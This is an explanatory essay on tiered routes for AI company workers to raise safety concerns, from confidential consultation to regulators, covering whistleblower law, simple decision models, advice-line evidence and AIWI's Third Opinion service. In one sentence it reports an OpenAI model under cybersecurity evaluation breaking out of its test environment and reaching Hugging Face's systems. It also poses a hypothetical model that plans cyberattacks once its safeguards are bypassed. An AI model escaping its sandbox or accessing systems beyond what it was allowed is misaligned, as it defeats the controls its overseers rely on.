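# Tiered escalation of AI safety concerns, from informal consultation to formal reports to regulators

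## Why AI workers asked for a step before the formal report

A tiered reporting system gives workers several places to take a concern, from the least formal to the most. A concern is a worker's suspicion, which nobody has yet checked, that something at the company is unsafe or unlawful. At an AI company, the first tier would be a consultation, in which the worker talks confidentially with an adviser without filing a report or committing to anything. The next tiers are an internal report, to a manager, a company reporting channel or the board, and an external report, to a public authority. The last is public disclosure, to the press or directly to the public. Escalating a concern means taking it to a recipient with more power to act on it.

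Whistleblower law developed around the later tiers. On Lawfare's podcast episode *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, defined whistleblowing as an employee, former employee or contractor reporting corporate wrongdoing, typically to the proper authorities. In his core example, an employee notices that her company is violating the law and tells law enforcement, and the company cannot legally punish her for it. Her report is a protected disclosure, and dismissing or otherwise harming her for it is retaliation. The example assumes that she knows what she has seen and that a law forbids it. At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (the exact definition varies by statute), an employee may be unsure what she has seen, or no law may forbid it.

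### What insiders see

The people who build and test a model usually learn of its dangers before anybody outside does. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argued that often nobody else has both the information and the expertise to identify a given model's risks. Governments can also learn about risks from safety evaluations before release, third-party audits and reports of adverse events, but in mid-2025 hardly any of these were mandatory in the United States. California passed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products only in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Tips matter even to a regulator with wide powers and long experience. By Bullock and Arnold's count, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator,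 had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified to senators in September 2024. He said that for long periods, vulnerabilities at the company would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). An outside evaluator who tests a finished model has no obvious way to discover such vulnerabilities.

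The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that advises people at AI companies. Its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) rates employees "significantly better able to detect risks" than hypothetical regulators. The guide bases this claim on employees' access to information and offers no measurements, and AIWI campaigns for stronger whistleblower protections. The claim still seems plainly right for security flaws and unpublished test results. It is weaker on how serious the risks are, because employees who see a problem first aren't necessarily good at judging it.

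### Dangerous, and perhaps lawful

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private-sector workers, who depend instead on a mix of federal laws, state laws and court decisions. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code has mattered most, because most of the big AI companies have their headquarters in that state. It protects an employee who reports a violation of federal, state or local law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. It doesn't protect a warning about a serious public danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies this as the most important gap.

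Bullock and Arnold use a hypothetical to show how wide the gap is. A company trains a model that beats its competitors. During a routine internal evaluation, its evaluators find that a user who gets around the safeguards can have the model plan and carry out cyberattacks. They think these attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release, the company adds safeguards that its own staff believe anyone could circumvent, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Before a disaster, nobody can say with confidence whether this is illegal, although after one an enterprising prosecutor might make some broad criminal statute fit. An employee who took the results in confidence to a government agency might have no legal recourse if the company fired her.

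A company may also break its own safety promises without breaking the law. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gave the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its safety policy, which is clearly risky and against company rules but may not violate any existing law. They suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps by adopting the "good faith" approach used in cybersecurity.

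Legislators have since closed part of the gap. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects certain employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their employer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* explains that the law covers only California-based staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group whose boundaries are unclear. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarizes it as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

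The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no catastrophe is in prospect. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending afterward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). To show what the lack of such protections means, Sayidali and colleagues cite a recent event in which an OpenAI model under cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They write that if an employee had foreseen the danger and warned a government body, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that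 employee.

### The worker who is not sure

A better statute would help workers who know what they have found, but many don't. *Laws Need to Catch Up to Artificial Intelligence's Unique Risks* (Lovely, 2024) gives an example from Todor Markov, an AI safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI when he spoke to the journalist Garrison Lovely. In the scenario, a company promises to test a model for dangerous capabilities, then cherry-picks results that make it look safe. A worried employee wants to tell someone but doesn't know whom, and can't point to a law that the company is breaking. The company releases the model, and a terrorist uses it to build a novel bioweapon. Several former OpenAI employees told Lovely that they found the scenario plausible.

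The employee in that story has no law to cite and no one to ask. The federal bill would supply the law, but it may do little about the lack of someone to ask, since its wording deliberately excludes vague fears. Bullock told Lawfare's listeners that the phrase "substantial and specific danger" is there to filter out unfounded worries about what future systems might do, and gave the example of a Google employee's claim that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Some filter like this is surely necessary, because agencies can't investigate every hunch and companies have real trade secrets to lose. But a sound concern can look much like a hunch at an early stage, so an employee who has one must guess whether the bill covers it, and may be unprotected if she guesses wrong.

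Some of the unease at OpenAI in 2024 was vague and hard to put in a formal complaint. Kantrowitz (2024) wrote in *AI Employees Should Have a "Right To Warn" About Looming Trouble*, published in his newsletter Big Technology, that safety staff had not left because of a secret, unsafe breakthrough. They feared that the company, as it then operated, might overlook future dangers.

Secrecy agreements make the doubt harder to resolve. A worker who wonders whether a test result is alarming would naturally ask an expert elsewhere, but a broad nondisclosure agreement appears to forbid that conversation. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even where no court would enforce them, because employees don't know this. They complain that the pending bills help only after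 someone has spoken, and "do nothing for the researcher still deciding whether to make the call".

### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

These problems became public through a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had been pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on governance and forecasting, refused to sign. In May 2024 he revealed that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

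On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton and ten other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Five of the signatories were current employees, and four of those five, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously.

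They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles. The first would end agreements that forbid risk-related criticism of a company and stop companies from punishing such criticism financially. Under the second, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Under the third, companies would support a culture of open criticism, with due protection for trade secrets. The fourth would bar retaliation against people who publicly share confidential risk information after other processes have failed.

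The fourth principle contains a rough order of escalation. The signatories accepted that workers should raise concerns internally first once companies have created an adequate anonymous process for doing so. Until then, they held, workers should remain free to go to the public.

According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety and security committee led by board members and company safety leaders. That meets part of the second principle at most, because a company hotline handles internal reports and doesn't give workers an independent expert to consult.

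### What Saunders wanted first

On the Big Technology podcast, Saunders said he wanted to be able to get feedback first from a neutral expert who was not a government official.

The letter had asked for something slightly different. Its second principle lists an independent organisation, alongside the board and the regulator, as a place to send a concern, whereas Saunders's expert would help a worker find out whether she has a concern worth sending. A company or a legislature could easily build a reporting channel and believe it had provided consultation, or vice versa.

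Even a worker who trusts the government has good reasons to keep officials out of that first talk. An official who hears of a serious danger may have to act on it. The worker can't then take her question back, and she will have made an external report by accident. Lovely proposed instead that Congress create a special inspector general as the point of contact for AI whistleblowers. Such an office might work very well for a worker who has already decided to report. Saunders himself told the Senate that insiders need "a clear point of contact" and legal protection, which is compatible with having both an informal first step and a formal office.

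The difficult part of his request is finding someone "neutral". If Bullock and Arnold are right that the people able to recognise a model's risks are often the ones who built it, then many of the best-qualified advisers work for the company in question or for a rival. An adviser from outside the industry may be more independent but less able to tell whether a test result is alarming. The design of a confidential hotline would need to address how to find advisers who are both independent and able to make that judgement.

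### Frazier's two claims

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier made the general case for such a step in *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (MIT Technology Review, September 2024). His case rests on two claims that need different evidence.

The first claim is that workers will raise concerns more readily if an informal, intermediate step exists. They might, because talking to an adviser is easier than filing a complaint and can turn a vague worry into something that meets a legal threshold such as "reasonable cause to believe". An informal step could also reduce reporting, if an adviser wrongly reassures a caller who would otherwise have reported, or if workers talk instead of acting. Only experience from real advice lines can show which effect is larger.

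His second claim is that regulators can respond more lightly when the stakes are lower, for example by asking the company a question instead of opening an investigation. A light response may be justified if the danger is small, or if someone has caught it early, while it is still easy to fix. An informal first contact doesn't justify one by itself, since a hesitant phone call can be about a catastrophic flaw. A regulator would still need to sort reports by seriousness and credibility before it could safely respond lightly to any of them.

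The two claims are also in tension, and a person could believe either without the other. A regulator can respond, lightly or otherwise, only to concerns it hears about, and it would not hear about those raised in the kind of consultation Saunders wanted. Workers may stop calling if the adviser passes their concerns on, but if the adviser keeps them private, the regulator benefits only later, when some workers decide after the consultation to file a report.

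The table lists the four tiers. An ombudsperson is a neutral, independent person who hears concerns informally and explains the options. The external report in the third row comes from a worker, unlike an incident report, which a company must send to an authority after a safety event.

| Tier | Recipient | Threshold for use | Record kept | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | An adviser, such as a hotline volunteer, an ombudsperson, an outside expert or a lawyer | A doubt or a question; no proof needed | No report; at most the adviser's own notes | Advice only; the worker decides what happens next |
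| Internal report | A manager, a company reporting channel or the board | A concern the worker can describe; legal protection often requires a suspected violation of law | A file that the company controls | An internal inquiry, a fix or no action; some risk of retaliation |
| External report | A public authority | For legal protection, usually a reasonable belief that the company is breaking the law or, under some statutes, creating a specific and substantial danger | An official file | Questions to the company, an investigation, enforcement or no action |
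| Public disclosure | The press or the public | No formal threshold; the Right to Warn signatories would try an adequate anonymous process first, where one exists | A permanent public record | Public and political pressure; usually the weakest legal protection |

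## Whether an intermediate step brings more concerns forward

Frazier's first claim is that workers raise concerns more readily when an informal step comes before the formal one. This could be true for three separate reasons. An adviser may know something that changes the worker's estimate of how serious her concern is. She may be willing to make a call that commits her to nothing, even if she would never have filed a complaint. And after telling one person, she may find it easier to tell the next. These factors don't always affect reporting in the same direction.

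### What an adviser's opinion does to the number of reports

Suppose a worker files a report only if p × B exceeds C, where p is her probability that the concern is serious, B is the value to her of having a serious concern handled, and C is the burden on her of reporting, in effort, fear and risk to her career. If B is 100 and C is 30, she reports whenever p is above 0.3. These figures are made up, and only the ratio of C to B matters, because it sets the probability above which she reports.

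Now suppose she can consult an adviser who correctly identifies 80% of serious concerns and 80% of harmless ones. If 100 workers each put p at 0.2 and are right on average, 20 of them have a serious concern. Without the adviser, all 100 stay silent, because 0.2 × 100 is only 20. The adviser recognises 16 of the 20 serious concerns and mistakes 16 of the 80 harmless ones for serious. The 32 workers whose concerns he calls serious should now put the probability at 16 in 32, or 0.5, so they report. The other 68 should put it at about 0.06, so they stay silent.

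Next, suppose 100 workers each put p at 0.4 and would all report without advice. The adviser gives a warning to 32 of the 40 with a serious concern and to 12 of the 60 with a harmless one. Those 44 raise their estimate to about 0.73 and report. The other 56 lower theirs to about 0.14 and don't report, although eight of them have a serious concern.

| Per 100 workers | Reports filed | Serious concerns reported | Needless reports |
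|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, no adviser | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| p = 0.2, with adviser | 32 | 16 of 20 | 16 |
| p = 0.4, no adviser | 100 | 40 of 40 | 60 |
| p = 0.4, with adviser | 44 | 32 of 40 | 12 |

Consultation can raise or lower the number of formal reports, depending on who calls. It can also lower the number of reports while raising the number of serious concerns reported. If 100 people call, half with a 0.2 probability that their concern is serious and half with a 0.4 probability, reports fall from 50 to 38, but serious concerns reported rise from 20 to 24. Judging a hotline only by the number of reports would make this improvement look like a failure.

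At p = 0.4, advice prevents 48 needless reports but loses eight serious ones. That is a gain only if missing a serious concern is less than six times as bad as handling a needless report, which is probably true for a late filing but plainly not for a flaw that could kill people. The worker's own B reflects what the matter is worth to her, which may be far less than what it is worth to everyone else.

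If the adviser's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, his advice changes nobody's decision. A worker who starts with a 0.2 probability that a concern is serious rises only to about 0.27 after a warning and still stays silent. One who starts at 0.4 falls only to about 0.31 after reassurance and still reports. This is a problem for frontier AI, where advisers who are both independent and expert may be hard to find. The type of mistake the adviser makes also matters. If he recognises 95% of serious concerns but raises false alarms over 40% of harmless ones, workers at 0.4 fail to report only two of 40 serious concerns, and those at 0.2 report 19 of 20. At least with these numbers, a worker who knows that the adviser tends towards false alarms still has reason to follow his advice.

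An adviser who is right 80% of the time changes the decision only for workers whose initial confidence in their concern is between roughly 0.10 and 0.63. Regardless of his opinion, workers above that range report and those below it keep quiet.

### The price of the first call

Consultation also burdens the worker, and in the model she calls only if that burden is smaller than her expected gain from the advice. Among 100 workers at 0.2, advice leads to 16 serious concerns handled, worth 100 each, and 32 reports, each with a burden of 30. The net gain is 640, or 6.4 per worker. For workers at 0.4, the same arithmetic gives 8.8 per worker. A worker will therefore call only if the burden is less than a third of that of a formal report.

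Whether an intermediate step brings more concerns forward depends on confidentiality. Suppose a worker fears a one-in-four chance that her employer will learn of the call and impose the full loss of 30. Her expected loss from calling is then 7.5. The worker at 0.2 now stays silent instead of calling. The worker at 0.4 still calls, but advice makes her less likely to report. So a hotline that workers don't fully trust could lose the callers it was meant for and keep those who would have reported without it. This result depends on the chosen numbers, but it is a reason to doubt that an intermediate step with weak confidentiality is better than none.

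Most of the evidence on the harm people risk by reporting concerns comes from people who eventually suffered it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news articles and academic work to fill in 58 fields on the person, organisation, wrongdoing and motives. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range that counts only confirmed cases at the low end and adds all unclear cases at the high end.

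The whistleblowers' three main deterrents were fear of losing social standing (47 to 77%), fear of retaliation (43 to 83%), and doubt that anyone would act (40 to 83%). The fear of retaliation was realistic, since 57 to 67% suffered it. Between 20 and 30% unjustly lost their jobs, and at least four of the 30 received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43 to 57%.

An adviser could reduce some of these costs, and so lower C, by explaining which disclosures the law protects and how to report anonymously. If C falls from 30 to 15, the worker whose estimate is 0.2 reports even though that estimate hasn't changed. The adviser can't stop colleagues from shunning her, and can't make a company or a regulator act.

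The 30 cases are much better evidence about the harm people risk by reporting than about uncertainty over whether something is wrong. At least 90% of the whistleblowers had what Beri and Baker call complete knowledge, which means understanding the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The sample includes hardly anyone like an AI researcher who wonders whether an odd test result matters. Everyone in it also overcame the deterrents to reporting, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many others stayed silent because of them.

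Evidence from AI workers themselves is more limited but more directly relevant. In AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, one insider reported not being well informed about the employer's whistleblowing procedures and said that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Even asking how to report may single out the first insider, but an adviser outside the company could answer the question without the employer knowing that anyone had asked. Both quotations come from people willing to talk to an advocacy group for whistleblowers, so they can't be used to estimate how common such feelings are.

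Loyalty is harder to deal with. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) lists fear of the consequences and a conflict between personal values and loyalty among the reasons insiders keep quiet, and proposes an ethics board as a trusted contact point. A worker who feels disloyal about going to a regulator may feel much the same about calling a stranger. If so, the informal step is easier for her only if she thinks of it as asking a question rather than informing on colleagues.

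Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people weigh benefits and drawbacks when deciding whether to report. A 2023 review of experiments by Wallmeier, which Beri and Baker cite, found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. An intermediate step reduces the drawbacks of reporting rather than adding a benefit, so applying the finding to it requires a further, fairly mild assumption.

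### Whether telling one person leads to telling another

People who raise concerns often do so more than once, to a series of recipients. The best record of such a series comes from a British telephone advice line run by Public Concern at Work, a charity independent of employers and regulators. It gave free advice to people who wanted to raise a concern about their workplace, but it didn't investigate anything. Its advisers took notes at each call in case the caller rang back. For *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) coded the notes for 868 cases, from calls made between August 2009 and December 2010. They recorded up to four attempts by each caller to raise the concern, with whom, and what followed.

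| Attempt | Callers | Inside the organisation | Outside | Trade union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |

Among the callers, 52% had started with their line manager and 22% with higher management. At the second attempt, the share going to higher management rose to 33%, and use of audit and compliance teams, regulators and other outside bodies also grew. Vandekerckhove and Phillips think callers were looking for a more independent listener each time, which fits the figures better than a simple switch from internal to external reporting.

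Of the 868 people who raised a concern once, 56% did so again, and 29% of those made a third attempt. These figures don't show whether raising a concern makes it easier to raise it again. If it did, one might expect the share who continue to rise, but the share could fall for other reasons. Some people stopped because somebody fixed the problem, and others may have continued without calling the advice line again, in which case the notes would not record their later attempts.

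Workers can also escalate because management's response angers them, rather than because the earlier step was easy. Rothschild and Miethe (1999), as summarised by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers and found that many had become whistleblowers almost by accident. They told their line manager and then senior management, each time expecting someone to put things right, and considered going outside only after both had failed them. Management's attempts to discredit or punish them turned them from concerned employees into determined ones. A friendly talk with an adviser would not provoke that anger, and it might even let the worker feel that she has done her part.

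The same interviews fit the decision model poorly, because the whistleblowers almost never accurately foresaw what speaking up would bring. A worker who badly underestimates C will report when the model predicts she will stay silent. An honest adviser would correct her, which might stop her from reporting. Losing that report seems acceptable, since the alternative is to rely on workers not knowing what may happen to them, but it is another way consultation can reduce the number of reports.

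In one experiment, Mansbach and Bachner (2010) gave Israeli nurses written scenarios about possible harm to patients and asked how likely they would be to take the matter to the wrongdoer, a central ethics committee, a professional body and the press. Willingness fell with each step. Each recipient was more daunting than the one before, and the nurses were only imagining their choices, so the decline doesn't count against momentum. The experiment also didn't test whether nurses who first talked to a confidential adviser would then decide differently.

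A survey of British health service staff offers a more encouraging hint. Lewis and Vandekerckhove (2015) found that staff who followed their organisation's whistleblowing procedure were more likely to report outside it if internal recipients did nothing or retaliated. The procedure may have given them confidence or shown them where to go next. But people who follow a procedure are probably more determined already, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. It is better evidence that staff prefer to talk before putting a concern in writing. 52.3% first raised their concern informally with a line manager, while 7.3% did so in writing.

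### When people call for advice

Few callers in the British sample used the advice line as a first tier. Only 5% rang before raising the concern with anyone, while 38% rang after one attempt, 39% after two, and the rest after three or four. Most callers wanted to know what to do after speaking up had gone badly.

However, the 5% figure understates how many callers sought advice before raising a concern. Vandekerckhove and Phillips began with 1,000 callers and set aside 132 who had expressed only an intention to raise a concern. Those 132 had also called before telling anyone. The 5% can only refer to the remaining 868, which makes about 43 people. Adding the 132 brings the total to roughly 175 of the original 1,000, a sizable minority.

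The 132 are the callers who most resemble the hesitant AI worker, but nobody knows what they did next, because the charity learned of a later attempt to raise a concern only if the person rang back. Some may have gone to their manager and had the problem fixed, while others may have decided to say nothing, whether or not the adviser encouraged that. Calling each of them a few months later would have provided more evidence about Frazier's claim than all the other figures in the study, though it might have broken the promise of discretion that led them to ring.

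The charity's name and reputation may explain some of the timing. It described itself as "The Whistleblowing Charity", and people who only have a doubt don't think of themselves as whistleblowers. An AI hotline with a less forbidding name might get earlier calls. This is speculation, but such a name would be easy to try.

### Who goes outside first

Studies of the order in which people report give very different results, which vary with how each sample was gathered. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, half of the first reports and at least 83% of the last ones went outside the organisation. Fewer than 9% of callers to the British advice line had gone outside first. In two surveys of Australian public servants by Donkin, Smith and Brown (2008), 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90% stayed there.

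The most likely explanation is that whistleblowers become notable by going to a journalist or an outside authority, so a list of notable whistleblowers is full of people who did. The advice line falls between the list and the Australian surveys, since people call it when things have gone wrong. The surveys are the best of the three sources on ordinary behaviour, although civil servants in Canberra and machine learning engineers in San Francisco work under different rules and for very different pay.

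The debate about AI has also drawn on whistleblower figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which paid awards to 108 people in fiscal year 2021. About 60% of them were current or former insiders, and more than 75% of those insiders had raised the matter internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew, the National Law Review reported. *Call on AI Companies* states that three-quarters of award recipients first tried to address the concern internally. If that figure rests on the 2021 data, it is too high, because three-quarters of 60% is about 45% of all recipients, or 49 people, and some of those 49 may not have told anyone at the company.

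The yearly samples can be tiny. In fiscal year 2019, the SEC counted seven of eight award recipients as having reported to the company, so two different recipients could have changed the share by 25 percentage points. The figures also include only people who won an award, which requires a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. The award rules affect whom people tell first, too. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers need not report internally, but doing so can increase their award percentage. Some may have gone to compliance first because a lawyer told them it could increase their award.

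Most workers who raise a concern first take it to someone nearby, usually a manager, and those who continue look for someone more independent. They already behave as though there were tiers, so an informal first tier would fit their habits. But the order in which people use the present tiers can't show that a new one would lead anyone who now stays silent to speak up.

### The workers who never spoke

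Nearly all of this evidence leaves out people who saw something and told nobody, who are the people an intermediate step is meant to reach. Because their cases include only successful whistleblowers, Beri and Baker also gathered what they could about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and kept quiet. This information was too sparse and imprecise to publish as data, and they used it only to help judge motives.

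Vandekerckhove and Phillips's sample leans toward failures, because a worker whose manager promptly fixes the problem has no reason to call an advice line. This bias shows in the figures on retaliation. Notes on the first attempt to raise a concern mention a response from management in only 331 of the 868 cases. In those 331, 29% of the callers lost their jobs, 64% suffered retaliation short of dismissal and 7% received support. The recorded job losses come to about 11% of all callers, so quoting the 29% alone would frighten workers more than the data justify.

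They also could not code how severe the wrongdoing was or whether the caller was mistaken about it. Both omissions matter because the decision model's results depend on how many concerns are serious and how well an adviser can tell which ones are.

None of the studies that traced or surveyed reporters compares workers who had an intermediate step with similar workers who did not. The closest is the health service survey, which compares people who chose to follow a procedure with people who chose not to. Research on confidential advisers in Dutch organisations is more relevant in subject, because their role is to hear employees' doubts before any report. *What works* (2019) concluded that management's support, a clear description of their duties and help from supervisors are important for these advisers. Those are conditions for doing the job well, and an organisation that meets them may already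 have had a healthier culture.

A large AI company could test whether an intermediate step brings more concerns forward by opening a confidential advice service to randomly chosen departments first and to the rest a year later. Everyone in both groups, including those who never called or reported, would answer an anonymous survey about whether they had had a safety concern and what they did about it. The main outcome would be the share of serious concerns that reached someone able to act, and how quickly, rather than the number of reports. Serious concerns may be too rare for one company to learn much in a year, so several would probably have to take part.

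Until somebody does this, the case that an intermediate step brings more concerns forward rests on reasoning and indirect evidence. The argument that it makes raising a concern easier looks solid enough to act on, because fear and distrust are common, people prefer talking to writing, and a confidential call is cheap to offer. The argument about information could support either more or fewer concerns coming forward, and the argument about momentum is close to a guess.

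### Delay and absorption

A sceptic can accept that an intermediate step draws out hesitant workers and still object that it delays or stops the most important concerns. A worker who would have taken a grave finding straight to a regulator may choose the gentler option of consulting an adviser, then lose weeks waiting for a call back and gathering more documents at his suggestion. Or the adviser may tell her that it is probably nothing, and she may drop the concern. In the model, this harm is the loss of one in five serious concerns among workers who would otherwise have reported.

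Both halves of the objection have some support. On delay, the SEC reduced eight whistleblower awards in fiscal year 2025 because the whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long to report. On absorption, *Strengthening Internal Reporting Systems* (2023), a qualitative study of Dutch confidential advisers, found that advisers put most of their effort into supporting the people who came to them, often at the expense of informing employees and signalling problems to management. Several people may therefore raise the same fault with an adviser without management hearing of it.

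Few of the concerns that an intermediate step might absorb would otherwise have gone straight to a regulator. In the British sample, only 3.6% of callers, or about 31 of 868, had gone to one at their first attempt. Far more had gone to a line manager, and concerns were already being absorbed there. Of the 349 callers whose notes record what followed a first approach to a line manager, 89% thought that nothing was being done or had little faith in the investigation. For more than a quarter of all 868 callers, a line manager was the last recipient on record. A manager may bury a concern to protect a deadline, a budget or himself. An outside adviser has no such motive and can tell the worker that being dismissed is no reason to stop pursuing the concern.

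The delay a consultation adds should also be compared with how long people already take to report. About a third of the British callers described wrongdoing that had gone on for between six months and two years, though they hadn't necessarily known of it all that time. Beri and Baker found that at least 67% of their whistleblowers made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so some of them may still have worried privately for many months. A two-day consultation adds little to a wait of that length and may shorten it.

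Limited evidence also suggests that an earlier step needn't weaken a later report. Among callers who had gone to a regulator first, 42% (8 of 19) felt that nothing was done, compared with 31% (10 of 32) when the regulator was their second recipient and 28% (5 of 18) when it was their third. Vandekerckhove and Phillips infer that regulators are less likely to neglect a concern that somebody else has already heard. However, the groups are so small that the trend could easily be chance. The earlier recipient was also usually a manager, and a regulator may give less weight to an earlier call to a hotline. In one American case, described in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), a whistleblower kept reporting internally until the employer investigated itself and turned over its findings. The whistleblower received more than $37 million.

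This reply works for the average concern but is weaker for the most serious ones. The 31 callers who went straight to a regulator may have had the most serious concerns, but nobody coded severity, so this can't be checked. If they did, diverting even a few of them could do more harm than the good gained from a hundred hesitant callers coming forward. The comparison with months of private worry also fails when time is short. A worker who believes a dangerous model will be released publicly tomorrow can't spend two days on a consultation, and an adviser who understood her situation would tell her to skip it and report at once.

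The harm from advisers' mistakes depends partly on how many advisers there are. Suppose two colleagues notice the same serious flaw, each starts at p = 0.4, and each consults a different adviser with 80% accuracy whose errors are independent. The chance that both drop the concern is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they instead reach the same expert through a hotline, and the expert gives both the same answer, the chance is 20%. A caller with a grave concern therefore has more need of a second opinion before dropping it when the industry relies heavily on one adviser.

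## How confidential consultation works

Workers at AI companies already seek advice informally. In late 2022, Nathan Labenz was an outside tester of GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and came to think the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that he consulted friends in AI safety and then went to OpenAI's board, and that OpenAI dismissed him from the project for it. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, staff at several companies discussed it in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

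Friends and colleagues are easy to reach, and colleagues may already know the facts. But they haven't promised to keep the conversation private, colleagues have reason to fear the same employer, and some workers don't know anyone suitable to ask. A consultation service tries to give any worker an adviser who knows the field and will keep the conversation private.

### From first contact to deletion

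AIWI's *Third Opinion* is the clearest working example of confidential consultation in AI. AIWI developed the service with one of the 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers and launched it late that year. It only helps workers judge whether what they have seen is cause for concern, and it doesn't accept disclosures of confidential material.

She makes contact through an online form that opens only over Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AIWI advises her to avoid any work computer, to use a public network she rarely uses, and to have a language model running on her own machine rewrite her question so that her writing style doesn't identify her. She doesn't have to give her name or her employer's, but she must confirm that she is honestly looking for help and say what type of organisation she works for. The form then gives her login details. AIWI stores no email address, so she has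 to keep logging in to check for a reply.

The question must contain nothing confidential. AIWI illustrates this with an imaginary employee, Tom, whose company, Omega AI Labs, doesn't publish the evaluations it runs on its models. Tom suspects that this is inadequate for a company of its size, but he may be overreacting, and he doesn't want to reveal the practice to outsiders. He first asks whether his lab should publish its evaluations. AIWI's staff then offer him an anonymous call, in which he doesn't give his real name and leaves his camera off. Together they turn his question into three: what should determine whether a lab publishes its evaluations, when it should or shouldn't publish them, and what leading labs have done publicly.

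This rewording makes the consultation possible, because an expert would have to know about Omega to answer Tom's original question. Tom now asks only for a general standard, which he can compare with facts he never reveals. For example, if the experts reply that a lab should publish whenever its model passes a certain level of capability, Tom can check privately whether Omega's model does.

He also helps to choose the experts. He knows of two independent researchers who work on the subject, and AIWI knows a third. AIWI recruits experts for each question rather than keeping a standing panel, and it doesn't guarantee that it will find any. Experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. They may let it inform their own research without revealing its source, but they must never advise a worker to break a contract. By default AIWI doesn't tell workers who the experts are.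 A worker can ask for the experts' names, which AIWI shares if the experts agree, and can refuse to let any expert who stays unnamed see the question.

In the example, gathering the answers takes about three weeks. AIWI passes them to Tom and would relay any follow-up questions. He uses them to persuade his team to change its policy, so nobody files a report.

If he had still been worried, AIWI could have referred him to a legal support organisation, where he could describe the confidential facts under legal privilege. AIWI also offers to introduce the same experts to those lawyers where the law permits. Conversations with AIWI itself don't have that protection. In its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, AIWI warns workers who ask for help choosing one that the exchange isn't privileged and could come out in later legal proceedings. The legal risks of consulting anyone at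 all are a separate matter, but the lack of privilege is a good reason for an adviser to want as few facts as possible.

AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or sooner if the worker asks. It promises never to act on a question without her explicit consent.

### Questions that give the worker away

Tom's question is easy to make anonymous because it concerns a norm that applies to every lab, and many people could plausibly ask it. AIWI asks workers to make a question as specific as possible, but also to rephrase it if a knowledgeable member of their own team could read it and tell who had sent it. These two instructions often conflict when the concern is technical.

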